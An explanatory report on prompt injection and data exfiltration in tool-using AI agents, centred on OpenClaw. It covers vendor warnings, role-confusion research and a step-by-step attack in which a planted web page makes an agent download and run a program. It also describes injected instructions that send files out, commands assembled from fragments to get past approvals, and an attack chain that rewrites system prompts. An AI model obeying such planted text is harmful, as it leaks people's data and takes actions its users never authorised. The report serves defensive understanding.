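# Prompt injection and data exfiltration risks in enterprise deployments of tool-using AI agents

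## What is a personal AI agent, and what is prompt injection?

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer for one person and can use that person's accounts, files and messages. It is one kind of tool-using agent. Every tool-using agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. A plain chatbot only displays the model's answers, but in a tool-using agent the model also chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email. The software around the model carries out these actions one after another until the task is complete.

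OpenClaw is a widely used personal agent. It is a free program that people install on their own machines and talk to through WhatsApp, Slack and similar services. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warned companies about it early in 2026, as did Cisco, Microsoft and the research firm Gartner. Their main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read and the agent acts on them.

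### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks their agent in a chat message to look up the town library's Saturday opening hours and add them to a file of weekend plans. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for choosing its next step. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, saved notes about the user, the conversation so far and the new request. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model has no access to the user's history, or to its own capabilities, unless the software puts them there.

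The model reads the context and produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, in this case a web search for the library's hours. The software, not the model, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then rereads the whole context and requests the library's own page, and the software fetches the text and adds that too. Next, the model requests a new line in the weekend file. Once the software has written the line and reported success, the model has no more requests to make, so it writes an ordinary sentence to the user and the loop ends.

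Most current agents work this way. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides a run into intake, context assembly, model inference (when the model produces its output), tool execution, streaming of the reply and persistence (saving a record). Before it executes a tool call, OpenClaw checks that the call has the right form, for example that it contains a number where the tool requires one. A harmful request can pass this check if it is well formed. The default time limit is 48 hours for each attempt by a model, so the person who made the request may be asleep for much of the run.

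### OpenClaw and its parts

Peter Steinberger, a developer in Austria, started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) used the version history to trace its names from Warelay to Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot (on 27 January 2026) and, three days later, OpenClaw. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit with paid staff, now runs the project. OpenAI is one of its donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

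A user's message first reaches the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes this as a single long-lived process that holds the connections to all the messaging services. It runs on a laptop or a server, and by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The gateway passes messages from every service to the right agent and conversation.

The agent runtime then runs the loop. It builds the context, sends it to the model, intercepts the tool calls that come back and has them executed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), an independent account of the design, describes the model as a separate component. The model is usually an outside service, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, but it can also run on the user's own hardware. An agent on a company laptop therefore commonly sends its context, including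 any mail or documents in it, to a model supplier at every turn of the loop. Users accept that transfer when they connect the service.

What the agent can do depends on its tools. OpenClaw's *Overview* lists, among others:

- a shell tool, which runs typed commands on the machine much as an administrator would
- tools that read, write and edit files
- web search, a tool that fetches the text of a page, and a browser that the agent can operate
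- a messaging tool for sending replies and other messages
- a scheduler, which starts work at set times with nobody present

Mail arrives separately through a Gmail hook, software that reacts to new messages and passes each one to the agent in its own session. The owner can remove any of these tools, and the model then never sees their descriptions.

A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, whose text can enter the model's context. Users can write their own skills or download other people's from ClawHub, a public registry. OpenClaw's *Skills* warns users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code.

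The last part is persistent memory, the notes that an agent saves and reads again in later sessions. A language model retains nothing between conversations, so the software has to save these notes for it. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes plain text files on the user's disk. USER.md holds the user's preferences, phrased as directives to the agent, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. Both load at the start of a session. Dated daily notes hold rougher material, which the agent can search as needed. A background process called dreaming, on by default, promotes some of this material into MEMORY.md. In the library example, a remark such as "prefers the branch on the east side" could go into USER.md and shape every later search.

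*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists three differences between such agents and conventional chatbots: tools and skills, persistent memory, and access to the operating system. Many chatbots now also search the web and remember their users, but few people would give one a command line on their work laptop, so the third difference is the clearest.

### Self-hosted agents and managed assistants

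OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent, meaning it runs on a machine its user or company controls. When Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw, he promoted the agent by contrasting it with assistants that keep people's data on a supplier's servers. But whoever installs a self-hosted agent must also secure it by choosing the settings, installing updates, protecting passwords and deciding what the agent may access.

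A managed assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, is run and updated by its supplier inside a company's software. The company's administrators still make many of the decisions about it, but the supplier can fix a fault for all customers at once. Nobody can do that for the copies of OpenClaw on employees' laptops, and the company may not know about some of those copies.

The distinction is who runs the agent, and the underlying code can be the same. The OpenClaw Foundation reports that Microsoft Scout, a line of agents for businesses, uses OpenClaw technology with Microsoft's own security controls. Nvidia's NemoClaw instead installs OpenClaw on the user's own hardware, along with openly available models and a protective runtime, so the user doesn't have to rely on an outside service even for the model.

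Neither arrangement by itself prevents an agent from reading hostile text. Some of the earliest demonstrations of the problem targeted a managed product, Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. Willison (2022) proposed the name on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, for a trick that Riley Goodside had shown the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such instructions. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field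 and vulnerable software runs it.

Goodside's trick is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model. It does modest damage against a translation service, since attackers mostly get odd output in their own sessions or see the developer's hidden instructions. A personal agent that answers messages is more exposed, because a stranger who can reach it on a chat service can try to get it to use its tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sums up most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The straightforward remedy is for the owner to let only approved senders through.

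That remedy does much less against indirect prompt injection, where the attacker places text in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, instead of talking to the agent directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and on their own test applications built with GPT-4. When a user opened a web page beside Bing Chat's sidebar, instructions on the page could steer the model even if the user couldn't see them. The paper also describes attackers leaving such text on a public page for a search to bring up, emailing it to someone whose assistant processes the inbox, or tricking users into pasting it themselves. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues presented automated theft as a possibility for an assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and sends its own mail. An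 OpenClaw installation with a Gmail hook is now an assistant of this kind.

Suppose somebody has tampered with the library's page and added a line, in white type on a white background, that asks AI agents to send the user's weekend file to an outside address. When the user sends the same request as before, the software fetches the page and adds its text, including the hidden line, to the context. The model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from the ones planted in the page. If it follows the planted ones, its next tool call sends the file. The software carries out that call like any other, and the user may still receive a correct answer about Saturday's hours.

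An agent can receive hostile instructions even if only its user messages it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns owners that search results, web pages, emails, attachments and even pasted logs can carry such instructions. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, gives the example of an attack inside a forwarded "Good morning" message.

### Data exfiltration, and what changes in a company

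Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation. Prompt injection is one of many ways to do this, as is a dishonest employee copying files to a memory stick. Injections can also serve other purposes. Greshake and colleagues list fraud, falsified summaries, the spread of malicious software and attacks that stop an assistant from working. Exfiltration through an agent is hard to spot because the forbidden act can look just like a permitted one. A tool call that emails the quarterly accounts to the auditor has the same form as one that emails them to a thief, and only the recipient and the authority behind the request differ.

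A home user can suffer serious harm if an agent leaks private messages, photographs or bank details, but most of what the agent can reach belongs to that user, who chose to take the risk. An employee's agent can also expose shared folders, customer records and colleagues' correspondence, which contain the data of people who had no say in whether to take that risk.

Access tokens add to the risk. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and an agent needs such credentials for each service it uses on someone's behalf. In many companies, a single sign-on gives access to mail, documents, chat and the customer database. An attacker who gets an agent to reveal a token may no longer need the agent, because the token can work from the attacker's own machine until it expires or the company cancels it. Suwansathit and colleagues treat credential theft as a separate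 stage of an attack because it can give the attacker access beyond what the agent originally had.

Colleagues also differ in what they are allowed to see, and a single OpenClaw installation does little to enforce those differences. A trust boundary is a point where software should check input from a less trusted source before it can affect something more trusted. OpenClaw supports one such boundary per gateway, around a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent can in effect use its tools, so if the agent can open the payroll files, so can anyone on the team who writes to it. Under the default settings, an agent that runs outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) can also read the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. An earlier version of the OpenClaw guidance assumed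 a single-user personal assistant. The current documentation also covers teams, but it still prescribes separate gateways for people who do not trust one another, and this applies to any company with a personnel department or outside contractors.

A company is also accountable to others for the data it loses. Companies often promise confidentiality in customer contracts, and data-protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation require them to report many breaches of personal data to a regulator, and the more serious ones to the people affected as well. To report a breach, the company has to find out what data left, when and how, which is hard if the agent ran on an employee's laptop and nobody else knew it was there.

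## What did Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and others conclude, and on what grounds?

Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Microsoft and Gartner all published warnings about OpenClaw within about a month at the start of 2026. All four thought it was dangerous on an ordinary work computer, but they worded their conclusions differently and did not all give companies the same advice.

### The four verdicts

On 29 January 2026, Palo Alto Networks published a post concluding that OpenClaw "is not designed to be used in an enterprise ecosystem", and labelled this the authors' opinion. Taken literally, that is a mild claim, since an earlier version of OpenClaw's own guidance also assumed a personal assistant with a single user. The rest of the post is harsher. Its authors thought that the attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to get in, would remain "unmanageable and unpredictable" even after an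 owner had secured the control interface.

Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, issued its advisory in late January, and most people know it through the trade press. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) quoted Gartner as calling the risks "unacceptable" and the design "insecure by default". CSO Online's *What CISOs need to know about the OpenClaw security nightmare* (2026) reported that Gartner wanted companies to block OpenClaw downloads and traffic immediately, replace any corporate credentials the agent had accessed, and prohibit unvetted skills. Gartner wanted them to allow OpenClaw only in isolated virtual machines (simulated computers inside real ones), away from live business systems and with throwaway credentials.

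At Cisco, Chang, Narajala and Habler called OpenClaw "groundbreaking" for its capabilities but "an absolute nightmare" for security. Security Boulevard quoted their post in February. The post uses the name "molthub" for the skill registry, which suggests that they wrote it in late January, during the three days when the project was called Moltbot. They described the danger at length but didn't advise companies on whether to allow the agent.

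Microsoft's Defender research team wrote on 19 February that OpenClaw is "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". It said companies should treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", much like a program from an unknown source that holds working passwords. A company that has to evaluate OpenClaw could do so on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts created for the purpose and no sensitive data. For most environments, the team added, the right decision may be not to deploy it at all.

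### Why they thought it unsafe

Palo Alto Networks' main criticism was that OpenClaw has no enforceable trust boundary between untrusted input and powerful tools. Text from a web page, a message or a third-party skill can directly shape the agent's plan, and no separate rule controls whether that plan may run a command or send email.

The firm illustrated the charge with three everyday uses. In one, the user asks the agent to research a topic and write social media posts about it. Hidden instructions in a search result cause the agent to read secrets on the machine and publish them in the posts. The data leaves through a channel the user asked for, and no person checks the text first.

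Another user asks an agent to list the action items in their Telegram messages. The agent treats a link from an unknown sender the same as a message from family, and encryption offers no protection because the agent has to read the decrypted text. An instruction in a forwarded message can also stay in the agent's memory for a week or more. Palo Alto Networks considered this persistent memory a fourth danger, added to Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

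In the last example, a user installs a skill shared by another developer. Malicious instructions in the skill's description or code can make the agent steal secrets or send out private conversations.

Palo Alto Networks based all three arguments on OpenClaw's design. It reported no test or incident for any of them, and they don't show how often a current model would obey the planted text. But the arguments require few assumptions, because Greshake and colleagues had already steered Bing Chat with text on a web page in 2023, and OpenClaw has far more tools than Bing Chat had.

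Microsoft made much the same argument in terms of two supply chains. Skills bring in code from strangers, and mail, web pages and feeds bring in instructions from strangers. Both enter a single loop that runs with valid credentials. Microsoft expected three kinds of harm in an unguarded installation: an attacker obtains credentials or data, alters the agent's memory so that it keeps following the attacker's instructions, or gets it to download malicious code that takes over the machine. Microsoft's example attack was a "plausible compromise chain" rather than a case it had investigated, though it pointed to public reports of malicious skills.

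Gartner's grounds were more concrete, according to CSO Online. Researchers had demonstrated flaws that let an outsider run commands on a machine within hours of OpenClaw's installation. OpenClaw also stored credentials for other services in plain text, so anyone who broke into the machine got them, along with sensitive conversations. Developers can fix flaws of this kind, but a patch does much less to address Palo Alto Networks' complaint, because an assistant that reads the web has to pass strangers' text to the model.

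Chang and colleagues took up a question the others mostly passed over, which is why a company should care about a *personal* assistant at all. They gave five reasons:

- An agent with access to the system can become a hidden channel for leaks. It can get past traditional data loss prevention (DLP), the software that watches for sensitive data leaving a company, as well as web proxies and monitoring on employees' machines.
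- The prompt itself becomes the instruction to execute something, and traditional security tools have difficulty catching that.
- Attackers can manufacture popularity. Somebody had inflated the ranking of the malicious skill that Cisco tested until it stood first in the registry.
- Skills are packages of files that the agent loads from the local disk. They are still untrusted, and some of the most damaging behaviour can hide inside the files.
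- Employees install such agents as productivity tools without telling anyone. This is shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without approval.

The evidence for the five points is uneven. Cisco's test, in which OpenClaw ran one malicious skill, supports the points about skills, but a single hand-picked skill can only show that the attack is possible. The evidence on shadow AI comes from another firm, Token, which found employees actively using OpenClaw at 22% of its customers during a week of analysis, according to CSO Online. Those customers may not resemble companies in general, but the figure suggests that OpenClaw use is not limited to hobbyists at home.

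Microsoft recommends its own DLP software to audit or block agents that move sensitive data, which seems to conflict with Cisco's point about leaks. The two firms could both be right, since Cisco was writing about "traditional" tools and Microsoft's control acts on data that a company has already labelled as sensitive. Microsoft's control would do little for a company that has never labelled its files.

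### One product or every agent?

All four verdicts name OpenClaw, but most of the reasons apply more widely. Palo Alto Networks' scenarios apply to any agent with a shell, a mailbox and a web browser. Chang and colleagues' first reason concerns "AI agents with system access" in general. Microsoft's argument covers all self-hosted agents, which it contrasts with managed assistants. Gartner's four steps concern only OpenClaw, but Gartner also called OpenClaw "a dangerous preview of agentic AI", according to Resilient Cyber's *Week of February 10, 2026* (2026).

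The security firm Trend Micro compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found that they share many risks. It noted that prompt injection threatens any agent that relies on a large language model to reason. *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, from the research firm Forrester, therefore recommends a company policy on self-hosted agents in general, with a "very conservative" default and separate devices and accounts for any pilot. A general policy seems better, because a company could follow all four of Gartner's steps, let its staff install a rival program with the same access, and keep most of the risk.

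The firms' positions on isolated trials were closer than their language suggests. Resilient Cyber described Gartner as telling organisations to block OpenClaw entirely, but the steps that CSO Online listed allow for a virtual machine with throwaway credentials. Microsoft allowed nearly the same thing. Gartner's "unacceptable" and Microsoft's "not appropriate" on a standard workstation therefore lead to similar instructions for a team that wants to try the agent. Sophos, another security vendor, also accepted a disposable sandbox. Palo Alto Networks set no conditions for a trial in its January post.

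Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gave the strictest advice. He told CSO Online that security chiefs should prohibit OpenClaw altogether because "there is no security model", though he was looking forward to experimenting with it at home that weekend.

Two of the four organisations later took a softer line. On 13 March, a writer on one of Cisco's regional blogs credited OpenClaw's developer with stronger sandboxing and better moderation of the skill marketplace. The post described the agent as "maturing responsibly", though the writer would still deploy it in a company only with governance, scanning and network controls (Cisco, 2026). Gartner's *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), a Chinese-language webinar recorded on 11 May, was advertised as covering how to use OpenClaw safely. Its description mentions employees' increasingly pressing demand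 for the agent. Neither page withdraws the earlier warning, but the January verdicts alone are an incomplete account of the firms' current positions.

### Palo Alto Networks' OWASP table

Palo Alto Networks also measured the agent against the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, judged it open to "a full spectrum failure", and gave a table of ten risks in support. OWASP is a non-profit organisation whose lists of common security weaknesses many companies use as checklists. The entries in Palo Alto Networks' table are not those in the official list, which OWASP released on 9 December 2025 as *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

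| No. | Palo Alto Networks' label | Official OWASP label | Closest official entry to Palo Alto Networks' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection (direct and indirect) | Agent goal hijack | No. 1 |
| 2 | Insecure agent tool invocation | Tool misuse | No. 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agent autonomy | Identity and privilege abuse | No. 3, in part |
| 4 | Missing human-in-the-loop controls | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | None |
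| 5 | Agent memory poisoning | Unexpected code execution | No. 6 |
| 6 | Insecure third-party integrations | Memory and context poisoning | No. 4 |
| 7 | Insufficient privilege separation | Insecure inter-agent communication | No. 3 |
| 8 | Supply chain model risk | Cascading failures | No. 4 |
| 9 | Unbounded agent-to-agent actions | Human-agent trust exploitation | No. 7, in part |
| 10 | Lack of runtime monitoring and guardrails | Rogue agents | None |

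Some of the differences are only in wording or order. Memory poisoning, for example, appears on both lists under different numbers. But four official entries have no real counterpart in the table: unexpected code execution, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents. Palo Alto Networks therefore did not show that OpenClaw fails across the whole official list. It could probably have made a good case on unexpected code execution, because OpenClaw can run shell commands, so the mismatch does not always make the agent look worse.

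The ninth row is also weaker than the others, because Palo Alto Networks conceded that OpenClaw worked as a single agent and warned only about what future versions with several agents might do. The concern has more substance now than it had in January, because OpenClaw's current documentation describes several agents on one gateway.

Palo Alto Networks' earlier *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025), published the day after OWASP's release, discusses four of the entries under their official numbers and names, with one small change of wording. The January post directs readers to the company's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, which follows the official list, but does not explain why its own table differs from that list.

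The table is unsuitable for citing as an OWASP assessment of OpenClaw because its numbering differs from the official list. Its "A05" is memory poisoning, but the fifth official entry is code execution, so a security team that copies the label into a risk register could confuse colleagues. The individual rows are still useful as claims about the product. One row, for example, alleges that OpenClaw stores web page text, user commands and skill output in the same way, without recording how far to trust each or setting an expiry date. Anyone with a copy of the software can check that.

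The official list also includes evidence that managed agents are vulnerable, which limits Microsoft's contrast between them and self-hosted agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrated the list's first entry with EchoLeak, an attack that used hidden prompts to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a managed assistant, silently leak data.

### Do the warnings reflect what the firms sell?

A reader commented on the Cisco post with what they presented as their own agent's response, which was that the criticisms were mostly fair but that Cisco was "also selling their own AI security tools."

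Considerable evidence supports the objection. Chang and colleagues used the same post to launch Skill Scanner, a program that checks skills for malicious content. The scanner is free and open source, but one of its methods comes from Cisco AI Defense, a commercial product. The guide that Palo Alto Networks recommends at the end of its warning presents the firm's own Prisma AIRS software as the protection. Microsoft matched each of its recommended controls to Microsoft products and also sells the kind of managed assistant that fares better in its comparison.

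However, these firms gain more when companies adopt agents and buy controls for them than when companies ban agents. BizTech's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reported on DefenseClaw, Cisco's framework for securing agents, at a large security conference in March. ET Newsroom listed Cisco and Microsoft Security among the firms making their products work with OpenShell, Nvidia's software for controlling what OpenClaw can do. In the March post on Cisco's regional blog, the writer argued against shutting innovation down and then recommended Cisco products for controlling it. The softer tone probably reflects both improvements in OpenClaw and the fact that Cisco now had more to sell to OpenClaw users.

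Gartner sells no security software, but it does sell advice, and it benefits when companies are worried enough to buy it. OWASP is a non-profit, but the expert review board for its agent list included people from Cisco, Microsoft and the agent-security company Zenity, as well as from the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP's agreement with the vendors is therefore only partly independent.

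Public authorities, which have less to gain, reached similar conclusions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and told users and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems, as MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reported on 13 February, six days before Microsoft's post.

In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published more detailed guidance. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) raises five concerns: immature software, weak access control, exposure of sensitive data, untrustworthy skills and memory poisoning. It advises against using the open-source version in mission-critical environments, which include systems that handle sensitive data, and against installing it on anyone's main work device. IMDA drew on the experience of Microsoft and Tencent, among others,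 and took a count of malicious skills from Koi Security, a subsidiary of Palo Alto Networks. Two weeks later, the country's cyber security agency, CSA Singapore, endorsed the guidance. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledges "real productivity benefits" and sets conditions for organisations instead of telling them to ban the agent.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, broadly agreed but was calmer in tone. In an interview for *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), he described the security problems as fairly classic ones, in which people give the agent more authority than they realise and attackers take advantage. He credited OpenClaw's developers with trying to keep users alert, and thought it good that hobbyists were finding the problems before companies tried the agent. But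 the developers could not easily remove the underlying danger, because it comes from the same access that makes the agent useful.

OpenClaw's own documentation may be the least suspect source, because the project has every reason to reassure users. Chang and colleagues quote its admission that "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup." The project also warns about hostile web pages and third-party skills, as the firms do.

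People who sell nothing, and people who would rather the finding were false, also accept that outside text can misdirect an agent with broad access, so commercial interest does not explain away the basic finding. It matters more for how alarmed the firms sound and which remedies they recommend. Palo Alto Networks used the word "unmanageable", while the Singaporean authorities published several pages on how to manage the risk. Many of those measures, such as separate accounts, fewer permissions and human approval for irreversible actions, do not depend on a product from any of these firms. In their warnings, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Microsoft gave no figure for how often attacks on OpenClaw succeed. A company would need that figure to judge whether any product, including theirs, reduces the risk enough.

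## How does text that an agent reads become a command that it runs?

OpenClaw acts only on the model's tool calls, so a web page can't run a command by itself. An attacker has to write text that leads the model to make the wrong call. This can work because a language model can't reliably tell which parts of its context are instructions and which are only material to work on.

### One stream of text

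The model receives everything in its context, including the user's request and any text from a stranger's web page, as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). The open-source project OpenClaw works this way. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February, considers it typical because companies often base their own agents on such projects.

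The software labels each part of the model's input with a role tag, a short code that marks it as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others, so that a model treats a tool's output as information and not as commands. However, the tags are also text in the sequence. Training makes a model less likely to follow a command in a tool's output, but nothing inside the model rules it out.

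Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the tags work. They put the same passages of web text inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots, labelled them as tool output and applied the classifier. It gave the messages an average score of 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output across the four openly available models they examined. The models' internal state depended much more on how the text sounded than on its label.

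This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to send a secret file to an outside server, placed them in web pages, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Some templates stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly.

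Training helps against familiar attacks. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a web page contained a fake user command, and most models sent the file in 0–2% of attempts. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sent it in 26%. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack success rate rose to 56–70%. They concluded that the models had memorised known attacks but not learned to recognise who was speaking. This conclusion may be too strong for the newest models, since the classifier tests covered only fairly small models and the commercial models in the study date from 2025. But it would explain how a model can score almost perfectly on a standard test and then fail against a new kind of attack.

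### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and the resemblance can lead security staff to expect a similar fix. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

SQL is the language programs use to command databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a customer types as a surname into an SQL command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, for example so that it returns everyone's orders. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. What the command does is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the blank as a surname,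 even if it looks like SQL.

David C explains that a language model doesn't process instructions and data differently and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* that in these agents, "instructions are data".

The agent's job also makes it difficult to separate instructions from data. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but an agent has to interpret a web page to summarise it, and the same interpretation guides its next action. Users sometimes want the agent to follow a document's instructions, such as the steps for installing a program, and it could not do this if it never treated outside text as an instruction.

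Some software for running models on a company's own hardware can treat certain strings in a web page as genuine role tags, so the page could appear to end its own section and begin one from the developer. OpenClaw removes the common versions of these strings from outside content before the model receives it, much as a website neutralises quotation marks in a form to protect its database. This blocks forged tags but not ordinary sentences that sound like the user.

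David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. Ye and colleagues leave open the possibility that a different design or kind of training could give models a clean internal separation between roles, but they don't claim to have found one. For now, a company has to plan for some attacks getting past the model.

### One planted page, step by step

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks an OpenClaw agent on a work laptop to research a packaging supplier and write a one-page summary. An attacker has published a page about that supplier. A paragraph hidden from people who view the page in a browser tells AI assistants that they must verify the supplier's records by running a command. The command downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it.

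The model receives the employee's request together with descriptions of the agent's tools, including the shell. The company could have stopped the attack at this step by not giving the research agent a shell. OpenClaw advises owners to reserve high-risk tools, such as the shell and the browser, for trusted agents or explicit lists of permitted uses. Many owners will find that inconvenient, because the appeal of a personal agent is that one program can do everything.

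The model then requests a search, and the software fetches the attacker's page. A list of approved websites would have kept the page out, but it would also have prevented much of the research. A filter could remove invisible text, but the attacker has little need to hide text on a page that probably only agents will read. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are even weaker. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) judged OpenClaw's keyword-based protections inadequate because attackers can reword their instructions, and David C points out that they can do this in endless ways.

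Next, the software adds the page's text to the context. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content that label it external and untrusted. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking data this way made injection harder, but the protection still depends on the model following the markers. A stronger check is to have a separate agent, without dangerous tools, read the page and pass on only a summary.

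The model now chooses its next action. Its context contains the request to research the supplier and, further down, a paragraph that presents a shell command as part of that research. The safeguard at this step is the model's training. A model that resists the attack might ignore the paragraph or warn the employee about it, and a later section covers how often current models do so. In this example, the training fails and the model outputs a request to run the command.

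The software receives a correctly formed tool call, and nothing in it shows that a web page prompted it. A person could still refuse the command if the software asked for approval first. In May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default was to run commands on the host machine without asking, which the project calls "YOLO mode". A July version of the document describes a safer fallback, which helps only owners who have turned approvals on. If a command needs approval and the software cannot show the request to anyone, it refuses the command unless the owner has chosen otherwise.

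Approvals can also let harmful commands through. An owner may have pre-approved a programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything, so OpenClaw offers a stricter setting that still requires approval for code typed directly into a command. Approving commands one at a time is also a weak defence if each looks harmless. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, had an agent write harmless-looking fragments to files, assemble them into a script and run it. The script overloaded the processor and disconnected the gateway.

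Finally, the software runs the command under the employee's account. The downloaded program can open any file the employee can, and the operating system allows this because the account has permission. A sandbox could have confined the program, but OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and commands run on the machine that hosts the gateway unless the owner switches it on. A separate account with few rights would have limited the damage, and an egress control, a rule on which outside addresses the machine may contact, could have blocked the download.

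The agent then completes the summary, which may be accurate. The employee would have to look through a log of tool calls to find the extra command. David C recommends keeping such logs, partly because attackers are likely to need several tries and their failed calls can give an early warning.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, described how a similar attack on OpenClaw could continue. Planted text got the model to make unapproved tool calls that ran a script. The script added malicious instructions to the agent's future system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of its context), so the attacker could issue new commands from a remote server.

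A company can rely on some of the checks in this example more than others. Ordinary software enforces tool limits, approvals, sandboxes and account permissions, so persuasive text can't override them, although an owner can set them up badly. Markers and training work only if the model responds as its developers intended. David C therefore advises companies to concentrate on safeguards outside the model.

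### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the agent in this example a confused deputy, a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a printing service might be able to read every file on a computer. A user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so because it checks its own permissions and not the user's. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions.

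The fix requires a reliable record of who made each request. OpenClaw has one for incoming chat messages, because the gateway knows which account sent each of them, but it has no such record for the model's tool calls. The model generated the shell command from a context containing both the employee's request and the attacker's paragraph, and the tool call doesn't identify which of them prompted it. David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and says companies can reduce the risk and its impact but can't eliminate the risk.

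David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads strangers' email would then have only the tools that the company would give to strangers, and the purchasing agent would lose shell access as soon as it opened the supplier's page. The rule would have prevented the attack, but it would also block useful work. A programmer may want an agent to read a customer's bug report and then repair the software, which requires privileges that the customer doesn't have.

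*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser standard called the Rule of Two. An agent may have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems, and being able to change things outside itself. OpenClaw has all three by design. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last item also covers attacks in which no data leaves the company, such as a command that deletes the supplier database.

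### How hostile text reaches an agent

An attacker always needs control over some text that the agent is likely to read. How hard that is depends on the route.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A page of their own, or a way to add text to someone else's, that the agent's searches will find | A list of approved sites |
| Email | An address whose incoming mail the agent processes | A separate reader agent for outside mail |
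| Chat message | An approved account, a place in a channel the agent reads, or someone who forwards the text | Approval of senders and groups |
| Calendar invitation | The employee's address, and an agent that reads invitations from outsiders | Keeping unaccepted invitations from the agent |
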